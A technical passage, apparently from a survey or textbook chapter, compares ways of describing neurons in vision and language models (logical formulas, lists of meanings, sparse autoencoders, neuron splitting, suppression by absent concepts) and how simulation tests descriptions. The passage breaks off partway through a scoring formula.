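A weighted sum puts all of a neuron's concepts into one equation. Other researchers have joined the concepts in a logical formula, listed them as separate meanings, or replaced the neuron with several units that each respond to fewer things.

### Logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's top-0.5% threshold, labelled regions and overlap score (IoU), but searched for formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" instead of single concepts. OR merges two labelled regions, AND keeps only the part they share, and NOT takes everything outside a region. Each operation produces another region, so the same score applies.

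The dataset had 1,105 concepts, too many to try every combination, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They started with the ten best single concepts, extended each with every other concept, and kept the ten best formulas. They repeated this until the formulas reached a maximum length.

For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so the single label was misleading as well as incomplete. Terms with NOT are harder to interpret, because an excluded concept might suppress the neuron or just fail to activate it strongly.

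Part of the increase in overlap is automatic, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still choose a shorter formula. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

A formula can also combine seemingly unrelated concepts when the neuron's pattern is coherent. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas judged to have learned something meaningful, 28 had formulas whose concepts had no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detects vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. A weighted sum of the same three concepts would be just as confusing.

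Formulas are especially useful for describing conditional rules. Mu and Andreas also studied a small language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of its neurons was active mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, which the model used as evidence of contradiction. In this model, the neurons with the best-fitting formulas tended to be active on inputs where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). A closely fitting formula in the language model often described a crude shortcut, so a close fit doesn't mean that a neuron is doing something useful.

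La Rosa and colleagues used a formula of up to three concepts for each of the five activation ranges discussed earlier, so a neuron's full description can contain up to 15 concepts. To make five searches per neuron practical, they used the sizes and positions of the labelled regions to estimate the highest overlap each formula could have, then calculated the exact overlap only for the promising formulas. For a single range, this reduced the average number of exact calculations per neuron from 39,656 to 129, and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

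Even so, the formula for the highest range covered only 22% of the activations in that range, on average. The five formulas also don't give a rule for predicting activations. If a picture matches the formulas for both the second and the fifth range, the description doesn't determine which activation to expect.

### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards partial formulas that might have led to it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula within the usual limits on length and structure. For each partial formula, the search calculates the highest overlap that any extension could reach and a minimum that the best extension is guaranteed to reach. If one formula's upper limit is below another's guaranteed minimum, the search can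 safely discard the first formula and all its extensions.

They tested this on a dataset in which many labelled regions overlap. Beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. The loss in overlap was small. Among the affected ResNet-18 neurons, overlap averaged 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formula. The guaranteed search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search, while faster versions of beam search took about two minutes.

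Two formulas can fit a neuron equally well but suggest different things about it. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but no dining room in the dataset contains a ball pit. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has exactly the same overlap without suggesting this untested exception. The score gives no reason to prefer either formula, as with "dog" and "pet" in the regression.

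All these searches need concepts that people have already outlined. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses a segmentation model to outline whatever concepts the user names. This makes the vocabulary of formulas flexible, as SigLIP does for linear explanations, and keeps the information about location that linear explanations lack.

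For a scene-recognition network, the average overlap in the highest activation range was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human outlines. Each score uses its own set of outlines, so the higher score doesn't mean the model's formulas are more accurate. The method is more clearly useful where no suitable human labels exist. For a network that classifies bird species, formulas based on a dataset of labelled scenes included "pool table" and "car". With concepts chosen for birds, the formulas could refer to species and colours, and the overlap rose from 0.052 to 0.077.

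The description can change substantially depending on whether humans or a model drew the outlines. In the highest range of the scene network, the formulas from human and model outlines shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases, the pictures shared a visible pattern that had no term in either vocabulary, so the two searches returned different substitutes.

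### Formulas without a threshold

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which doesn't need outlines or a threshold. It uses the neuron's average activation on each picture and looks for the formula with the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random picture that matches the formula activates the neuron more than a random picture that doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

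INVERT named the correct class for 73% of ResNet-18's output neurons and 87% of DenseNet-161's, compared with 19% in both networks for Network Dissection. Output neurons are a favourable test for INVERT, as they were for CLIP-Dissect. *CoSy* (2024) notes that INVERT still requires a labelled dataset and more computation than CLIP-Dissect.

AUC tends to favour narrow formulas. Bykov and colleagues give three for neuron 88 in ResNet-18, each with a higher minimum on the share of pictures it had to cover:

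| Formula | Share of pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| Recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| A broader formula for public transport and motor vehicles | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Even with an AUC of 0.96, a formula can have many exceptions when the concept is rare. The first formula matches 150 of the 50,000 pictures, but on average about 2,000 of the others (4%) activate the neuron more than a matching picture does. The formula is therefore not a complete description of what activates the neuron.

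INVERT also tests whether a formula's AUC could be due to chance, at the standard 5% level. Passing this test is weak evidence when a search has selected the formula as the best. The vocabulary in these experiments contained 1,473 classes and categories, so about 74 would pass on average even for a neuron unrelated to any of them.

### Formulas and weighted sums compared

The earlier toy neuron, which has an activation of 5 for snow, 2 for dogs and 0 for everything else, shows what a formula leaves out. The table treats each picture as a single region and uses the most favourable threshold for each formula.

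| Description | Overlap (IoU) | AUC | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| snow OR dog | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 × snow + 2 × dog | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 |

"Snow" matches the active pictures perfectly if the threshold is between 2 and 5, as does "snow OR dog" if it is between 0 and 2. Both formulas also have a perfect AUC. But "snow OR dog" gives the same prediction for snow pictures and dog pictures, so it explains only two thirds of the variance in the activations (0.82²). Giving each activation range its own formula would distinguish them, with "snow" for values near 5 and "dog" for values near 2.

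A weighted sum does worse when a neuron activates only if two concepts are present together. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 4 for a dog in the snow and 0 for everything else, and that all four combinations of dog and snow are equally common. The best weighted sum is then 2 × snow + 2 × dog − 1.

| Content of the picture | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
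| Snow only | 0 | 1 |
| Dog only | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and snow | 4 | 3 |

Every prediction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1. The variance of the activations is 3, so the sum explains two thirds of it. The formula "snow AND dog", multiplied by 4, explains all of it.

The gap is larger for rare concepts. If each concept is present in a fraction p of the pictures, independently of the other, the best weighted sum explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance for an AND neuron, or only 18% at p = 0.1. For a neuron that is equally active when either or both concepts are present, it explains 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), or 95% at p = 0.1. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so adding them is almost the same as joining them with OR. Most concepts in a large vocabulary are rare, so a weighted sum of them can approximate OR well, but not AND.

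A neuron can easily behave like AND. If it adds 4 for snow and 4 for a dog, subtracts a constant 4 and replaces negative results with zero, its activation is 4 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear explanation omits the last step. A weighted sum could describe this neuron exactly if that step were included, or if the vocabulary had "dog in the snow" as a separate concept.

Which description fits better depends on how often neurons behave this way. La Rosa and colleagues found that OR joined most of the concepts in the formulas from Mu and Andreas's method, which favours weighted sums. However, La Rosa and Gilpin found that the formulas beam search missed often contained AND or AND NOT, so earlier results may understate how common these operators are. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin treat formulas and correlation-based descriptions as complementary, partly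 because only formulas are fitted to the locations of concepts. They also note that there is no established procedure for comparing the two.

### Lists of separate meanings

Neurons in language models often respond to patterns that no standard list of concepts would include, such as a plus sign marking a new line of code. Researchers therefore usually use a language model to write a free-form description of each neuron. Two recent methods produce several such descriptions per neuron.

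*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) starts with 1,000 pieces of text spread evenly across the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, which gives more variety than taking only the strongest. A second model converts each text to a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to divide the texts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 texts in each group that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that an earlier study had labelled as possibly having one meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an".

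To test a description, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it. They calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does. The table compares PRISM with methods that write only one description. For GPT-2 XL, the comparison uses GPT-4's descriptions from 2023. For the other models, it uses the combined method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

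| Units described | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma autoencoder units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best-of-five column overstates PRISM's accuracy because it allows five attempts. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. The real descriptions scored 0.20 and 0.13 higher. For GPT-2 XL, PRISM therefore offers five descriptions that are, on average, about as accurate as the earlier single one. That is an improvement if the five describe different things. For Llama, the average description was barely better than chance.

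PRISM always makes five groups, even if the neuron has only one meaning. The researchers use the similarity of the five descriptions to judge how varied the neuron's meanings are. Their comparison with human judgement used only six examples, labelled by one co-author.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, then breaks them into simple statements. A clustering algorithm groups similar statements, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then revises a representative statement from each group for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round. A separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and the method keeps the version that gives the highest correlation between predicted and real activations.

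Liu and colleagues studied 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. These figures compare NeuronScope with a version without revision, so they show that feedback from activations improves the wording, but not how much of the accuracy comes from having several meanings.

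The number of meanings depends on how GPT-4o phrases its statements, because the algorithm groups those statements rather than the texts that activate the neuron. One Llama neuron has three listed meanings: the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The last includes the other two. Another neuron has six listed meanings, including incomplete code and faulty code. Such lists can be informative, but they don't show that a neuron has that many distinct meanings.

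A list also lacks weights. Like "snow OR dog", "snow; dogs" would lead a reader to expect the same activation for both, and it wouldn't indicate what happens when both are present. Adding a typical activation to each item would help. Researchers could also use the descriptions as the concepts in a regression, which would combine the free wording of a list with the predictions of a weighted sum.

### Replacing a neuron with several units

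If a neuron mixes several signals, another option is to separate them before describing anything. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, introduced earlier, which replaces a layer's neurons with a larger set of units and reconstructs the layer from them. In one common version, training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the units' absolute activations).

The second term keeps most units at zero on any given input, just as the penalty in a linear explanation keeps most weights at zero. Another version, Top-K, keeps only a fixed number of the most active units. With both versions, researchers hope that each unit will respond to one thing, so that a short label will be enough to describe it.

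The reconstruction is imperfect, and some of what it loses matters to the network. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by splitting each neuron's incoming weights. They collect the image regions that activate the neuron most and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each of those activations. They then group regions with similar patterns of contributions, assuming that different concepts activate the neuron through different inputs. Each group gets its own subunit. If an input matters much more for one group than for the others, its weight goes to that group's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

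For example, suppose the toy neuron adds up three inputs, each with a weight of 1. The first input is active for snow, the second for dogs and the third for both. The first weight goes entirely to the snow subunit, the second goes entirely to the dog subunit, and the third is split equally between them.

| Picture | Three inputs | Snow subunit | Dog subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4, 0, 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
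| Dog | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subunits add up to the original neuron's value (before any step that replaces negative values with zero), so the network's output doesn't change. But the separation is incomplete, because each subunit still responds weakly to the other concept.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several autoencoders on the last layer of DINOv2, an image model. The next table includes a version of Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test that measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activations across the whole dataset. The last column is the share of variance in the layer's activations that the new units preserve.

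| Units | Score of a one-concept description | Classification accuracy | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.10 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.08 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 0.32 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.33 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| DUNE | 0.34 | 84.3% | 100% |

Autoencoders whose units were easier to describe preserved less of the original layer, and the one that reconstructed the layer almost perfectly had units no easier to describe than the original neurons. DUNE matched the best autoencoder on one-concept descriptions without losing accuracy. It also scored higher on a measure of how similar a unit's top-activating examples are, with 65 against 57 for the best autoencoder.

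The evidence that the subunits are meaningful comes from their description scores, not from exact reconstruction, since even a random division of the weights would add up to the original neuron. These scores are modest. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activations. Splitting also leaves more descriptions to read, because the comparison replaced each of the 768 neurons with eight subunits, or about 6,100 in total. DUNE splits each neuron separately, so several of these subunits may represent the same concept.

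### Units that nearly match a concept

Splitting neurons makes single labels more accurate only if the new units correspond to concepts people have. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* with an unusually well-defined concept, the first letter of a token. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they considered the units active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

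The chosen unit closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most units were too broad. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and units often responded to tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying concept as roughly "the letter near the start", but no description captured it well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their best rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the experiment but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

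A unit can also fail to activate on tokens that fit its label. In one autoencoder, the unit for "s" did not activate on 682 tokens that begin with "s". Of these, 306 activated a different unit, which responded to the fragment "st" and also to "estanding". The label "begins with s" would be wrong about some of the tokens that activate the first unit and some that don't.

The 5% figure depends partly on how Zhang and colleagues chose the units. They required a unit to cover 70% of a letter's tokens, which excludes narrower units that might each cover part of the letter. Single units did better in another of their experiments, which used ten image classes and five review-rating levels. For 12 of those 15 concepts, the best match in any autoencoder was a single Top-K unit, though that match was not necessarily close.

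Combining units with AND sometimes produced a clearer concept than either unit had alone. For example, one unit responded to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs related to sorting. Both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule for that combination scored 0.94. Zhang and colleagues found a well-fitting rule for 31% of the combinations they tested. Other combinations had no recognisable meaning, including one in which the two units were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

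## Concepts that suppress a neuron

A concept can also affect a neuron by lowering its activation. The neuron's top-activating examples then tend not to contain the concept, so they give no hint of its role. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept, with everything else unchanged, lowers the activation:

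activation(input with the concept) < activation(input without it).

Any decrease in a neuron's activation, however small, counts as suppression. The "concept" can be any set of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, whether or not people have a word for it.

A neuron suppressed by a concept needs a negative weight on an earlier neuron that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive input, because otherwise there would be nothing to suppress. That input can come from a second concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant that the neuron always adds.

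In an example from Hesse and colleagues, a classifier can recognise an Irish setter by its snout and feet, but it can also lower the score for "Irish setter" when it detects the snout of another breed, such as a Sussex spaniel. The absence of a spaniel's snout then counts in favour of the setter.

### Two ways to find a suppressor

Standard methods miss evidence that comes from a concept's absence. An attribution method estimates how much each part of a picture raises or lowers a number, such as a class score. In a photograph of an Irish setter, it can't highlight a spaniel's snout, because the photograph doesn't contain one. Searching for inputs that maximize the activation also misses suppressors, because it favours inputs without them.

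Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to compute attributions for a class on pictures from other classes. On a photograph of a spaniel, the snout should then get a negative attribution for "Irish setter". The second is to search for inputs that minimize the neuron's value. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so gives all suppressed inputs the same value. Researchers had generated minimizing images before, but had not used them to find concepts whose absence matters.

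The modified versions of attribution and the most activating patch were first tested on a hand-built network based on a model of how flies detect motion. Its first layer detects left-to-right and right-to-left movement between two video frames. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and the other averages the two. For the subtracting output, the standard methods showed only left-to-right movement, while the modified methods also showed that right-to-left movement suppresses the output.

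A second small network learned to classify pictures by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on a red and blue detector and a negative weight on a green detector, as in the construction above. Training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it.

### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

For each neuron in the last layer before classification, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most. They pasted a patch covering about 5% of the picture into a random corner and measured the average activation again. The patches were random, among the most activating for that neuron, or among the least activating. The experiment covered VGG19 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

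| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches lowered activations much more than random patches did. For the transformer, the table gives the lowest value at any position in the picture, so its figures aren't comparable with the other two networks'. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. In ResNet-50's earlier stages, the difference was large in the first but small in the middle two.

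These counts probably overstate how common useful suppression is. The researchers chose each patch because it gave the neuron a low value, so almost any neuron that responds differently to different patches would show some drop. They also measured each neuron before the ReLU and, in ResNet-50, before the network adds the output of an earlier layer. A patch can therefore lower the average just by producing strongly negative values in its own corner. Lowering three of the 49 positions in the grid by 2 each would reduce the average by 0.12, even if the response to the main object didn't change. The ReLU would then remove most of that effect.

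Hesse and colleagues also measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified picture, they found the neuron that contributed most to the prediction and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. This changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal, so they repeated the test while preventing every neuron from rising above its original activation. The least activating patches then changed 8.2% of predictions, and random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore changed some predictions, but far fewer than in the first test.

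Hesse and colleagues also looked at which patches suppress neurons that are important for particular classes. They found several cases in which a neuron responded to one class and was suppressed by a similar one, such as the dog breeds Border Collie and Leonberger. To illustrate each case, they selected three of the eight least activating patches by hand. For two of the neurons they also show all eight, which include several different concepts. This suggests that several concepts can suppress the same neuron, just as several can excite it.

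### Removing a bias that depends on absence

Missing a suppressor can have practical consequences. In a public collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions but not malignant ones. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture. They trained a version of ResNet-50 in three ways: with no correction, with a penalty on using the patch as evidence for "benign", and with a second penalty on using it as evidence against "malignant".

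| Correction | Patches on benign pictures | No patches | Patches on malignant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Presence only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Presence and absence | 89% | 81% | 59% |

The table shows accuracy on new pictures. With only the first penalty, the model correctly classified 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. It relied less on the patch to identify benign lesions, but it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

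Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their correction removes the bias is too strong, because the corrected model's accuracy fell to 59% when the patches were on malignant pictures (last column). A model that ignored the patches would be about equally accurate in all three columns. They base their conclusion on accuracy without patches, which matches that of a model trained on unbiased pictures (81%).

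### Suppression in a linear explanation

Hesse and colleagues argue that linear explanations miss encoded absences in networks that use ReLU. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights to activations after the ReLU, where a suppressed neuron and one that received no relevant input both have an activation of zero. According to Hesse and colleagues, this makes a suppressing concept indistinguishable from one that doesn't activate the neuron.

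A small made-up case shows that this is only partly right. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3 × bird − 4 × water), and that pictures with neither, either or both are equally common. The best weighted sum for its activation is then

0.75 + 1.5 × bird − 1.5 × water.

| Picture | Value before the ReLU | Activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Water only | −4 | 0 | −0.75 |
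| Bird only | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Bird and water | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Water gets a negative weight even though none of the activations are negative. Birds activate the neuron only when there is no water, so pictures with water have a lower average activation. Without the constant, the weights would be 2 for bird and −1 for water, so water's weight would still be negative.

The suppression disappears from the fit if no picture contains both a bird and water. The activation is then exactly 3 × bird, and water gets a weight of zero. This could easily happen when the labels are ImageNet classes. No picture is labeled both Border Collie and Leonberger, so the fit cannot show that Leonbergers suppress a neuron that responds to Border Collies.

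The negative weight is small when the two concepts occur together only rarely. If birds appear in a fraction p of the pictures, independently of water, the weight of water is −3p. When birds appear in a tenth of the pictures, the weight is only −0.3, even though water silences the neuron completely whenever it appears with a bird.

The greedy search in Oikarinen and Weng's method would probably leave water out in any case, because it ranks candidate concepts by signed weight and so almost never tries those with negative weights. In the four-picture case, the explanation would be 1.5 × bird, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the activations. Adding water would raise the correlation to 0.82.

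Ranking candidates by absolute weight would solve that problem, but not the problem of rare combinations. If birds and water each appear in a tenth of the pictures, adding water raises the correlation only from 0.943 to 0.949. This is less than the required gain of 0.02, so the search would try water and discard it. None of the linear explanations quoted earlier contains a negative weight, but because the search can miss suppressors, this is not evidence that those neurons have none.

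### Negative weights without suppression

A negative weight doesn't prove that a concept suppresses the neuron. Suppose another neuron computes 3 × bird, so water has no effect on it. Half of the pictures show water without birds, a quarter show birds without water, and a quarter show neither. If the vocabulary has no word for birds, the best fit is 1.5 − 1.5 × water. Water has the same weight as in the previous example, but only because the pictures of water contain no birds. Adding water to a picture of a bird would reduce the activation of the previous example's neuron from 3 to 0 but leave this neuron's activation at 3.

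Overlapping concepts can also produce negative weights. In the earlier stray-dog example, the weight of −1 in 3 × dog − 1 × pet corrects the prediction for pet dogs. This weight could equally reflect suppression or something else about the one stray.

Hesse and colleagues tested this distinction on the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas, where a term such as NOT blue means that the neuron's strongest activations rarely overlap with blue regions. When they pasted patches of the excluded concepts into images, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. The excluded concepts therefore didn't suppress the neurons any more than random patches did. A negative weight needs the same kind of test, ideally one that adds the concept to pictures that already activate the neuron.

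Even real suppression may be weak evidence of what a neuron represents. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) studied inputs that excite and suppress a neuron at the same time. In the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, the same pictures produced large positive and negative contributions to many neurons, even though different pictures activated each of those neurons most. Many of these shared pictures showed a single clear object, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle.

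Hamblin and colleagues suggest that superposition explains why some concepts suppress a neuron. If features overlap, a dog's face may slightly excite a neuron that has nothing to do with dogs, and negative weights may cancel the unwanted signal. They reproduced the effect in small networks trained to calculate the absolute values of six inputs. Unrelated inputs contributed nothing to an output when the network had 12 hidden neurons, but with fewer neurons they made positive and negative contributions that largely cancelled out. In large networks, there is no established way to distinguish this suppression from suppression that helps define a concept.

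### Fitting values from before the ReLU

Fitting the weighted sum to the neuron's values before the ReLU would solve some of these problems. In the bird and water case, this fit would recover the weights 3 and −4 exactly, and applying the ReLU to the prediction would then give the right activation for all four kinds of picture. The fit would also work if birds and water never appeared together, because pictures of water alone would have a value of −4 instead of 0.

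Another option is to put the ReLU inside the formula but still fit it to the final activations. This would describe the neuron correctly on the four kinds of picture, but it wouldn't determine how strong the suppression is, because ReLU(3 × bird − 3 × water) and ReLU(3 × bird − 10 × water) make the same predictions.

The main drawback of using the earlier values is that the regression would partly fit differences the network discards. It would count predicting −1 instead of −4 as a large error, although both values become zero. For a neuron that is usually inactive, these differences could determine much of the explanation and displace concepts that affect later layers.

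The explanation might also be harder to read. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six pictures that strongly activated a direction in InceptionV1, then asked them to find the most and least activating pictures among nine new ones. Participants identified the most activating picture well in all three layers tested, but were significantly worse at finding the least activating one in the middle and late layers than in the first. The two kinds of picture were often near opposites in the first layer, such as the same pattern with the colours reversed, but seemed unrelated in later layers. So a reader probably couldn't guess a description of a neuron's negative values from what activates it. A clear description may still exist, since La Rosa and colleagues found specific ones for strongly negative activations in DenseNet-161.

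Convolutional networks apply the ReLU at each position before averaging. If one position has a value of 4 and another has −4, the average is 0 before the ReLU but 2 after it. Even a sum that perfectly predicts the average before the ReLU therefore can't always predict the average activation. Fitting each position separately would avoid this problem, but would require the much larger concept matrix described earlier.

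No published study appears to have fitted a linear explanation this way. The closest work describes language-model neurons that can have negative activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, wrote separate descriptions of the most positive and most negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron has its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest and some of its most positive on phrases such as "east coast". Avrahamy and colleagues also generate a separate description for each sign. Neither method gives concepts numerical weights, and Choi and colleagues use only the most extreme activations.

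In many language models, negative values carry information that the network uses. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied models whose activation functions are smoother than ReLU and let small negative values through. In each layer, they selected the 1% of neurons whose values were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only the negative values to zero before the activation function. This made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They had to change 20% to 50% of each layer to harm general text prediction as much using the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, and that left grammar largely intact. For such models, a description that ignored negative values would miss part of what the neurons do.

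However, a negative activation in these models does not necessarily mean the neuron is suppressed. In Llama, a neuron multiplies two signals, and the product can be strongly negative when they have opposite signs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that the neuron then subtracts its output direction from the model's running total instead of adding it. Reversing the signs of both the second signal's weights and the output weights would flip the sign of every activation without changing the network's behaviour. The sign of a concept's weight therefore has no fixed meaning for these neurons unless the explanation also gives the output direction.

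## Testing a description by predicting activations

Researchers can describe the same neuron with a label, a formula, a list or a weighted sum, and all of these may sound plausible. Simulation tests a description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on inputs that weren't used to write it. The simulator, a person or a model, gets only the description and these new inputs. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the more of the neuron's behaviour the description captures.

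### From language models to images

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. The researchers rescaled each neuron's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, counting negative values as 0. They gave GPT-4 five 64-token passages that strongly activated the neuron, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. They then gave GPT-4 the description and new passages, without the activations, and it predicted a value for every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

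A simulated activation can be a fraction. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) ran OpenAI's simulation prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-4. At each token, Llama assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 10, and the simulated activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If Llama assigns 60% to 0, 30% to 5 and 10% to 10, the simulated activation is 2.5.

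The thousand or so closely matching descriptions mentioned earlier are those that scored at least 0.8. They cover about 0.3% of the 307,200 neurons that GPT-4 described. According to OpenAI's short summary, also titled *language models can explain neurons in language models*, people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability* that GPT-4 also simulated neurons less accurately than people did, and that scores fell steeply for neurons from larger models. Researchers still use the test. Liu and colleagues used it in 2026 to choose between versions of a description, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used it as one of four metrics, with Gemini Flash as the simulator.

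Oikarinen and Weng brought simulation to image networks by replacing GPT-4 with SigLIP. They wanted a simulator that could judge any concept in any picture roughly as a person would. They also wanted it to be a different model from the one that wrote the description, because two copies of one model share their mistakes. For example, one explanation quoted earlier begins with 5.03 × ocarina. Suppose SigLIP mistook many small, rounded objects for ocarinas. The word "ocarina" would then fit a neuron that responds to such objects. A simulator with the same fault would give the explanation a high score, even though a person reading it would expect the neuron to respond only to ocarinas.

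A related worry about language models is that a description could work as a private code that predicts activations well but means nothing to a reader. Atkinson and Feucht note that Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. Oikarinen and Weng's method is only partly protected against such problems, because its simulator is a second, larger SigLIP model.

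The test also requires much less computation with SigLIP, which converts each picture into a list of numbers once and can reuse that list for every new description. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on five to ten new passages, whereas Oikarinen and Weng could use all 10,000 test pictures from ImageNet.

### Two ways to score the predictions

For a picture x and an explanation with concepts c₁, c₂ and so on, the simulated activation is

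s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …,

where each w is a weight from the explanation and each P is the simulator's probability that the concept is present. A single label counts as an explanation with one concept and a weight of 1. *Beyond Top Activations* extends the test to logical formulas by calculating the probability that the formula holds. For descriptions with a separate formula for each activation range, it predicts the middle of the range whose formula holds, which supplies a rule that those descriptions lack on their own.

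The correlation score is

correlation score = average over test pictures of ŝ(x) × â(x).

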